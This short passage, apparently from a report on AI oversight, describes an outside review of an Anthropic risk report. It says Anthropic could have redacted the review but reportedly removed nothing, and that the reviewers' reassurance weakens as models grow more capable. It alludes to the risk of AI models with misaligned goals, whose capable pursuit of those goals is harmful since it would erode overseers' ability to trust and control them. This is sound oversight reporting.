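The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic removed nothing and that they did not change their conclusions. Their reason for reassurance will weaken as models become more capable, even if the models' goals get no worse.
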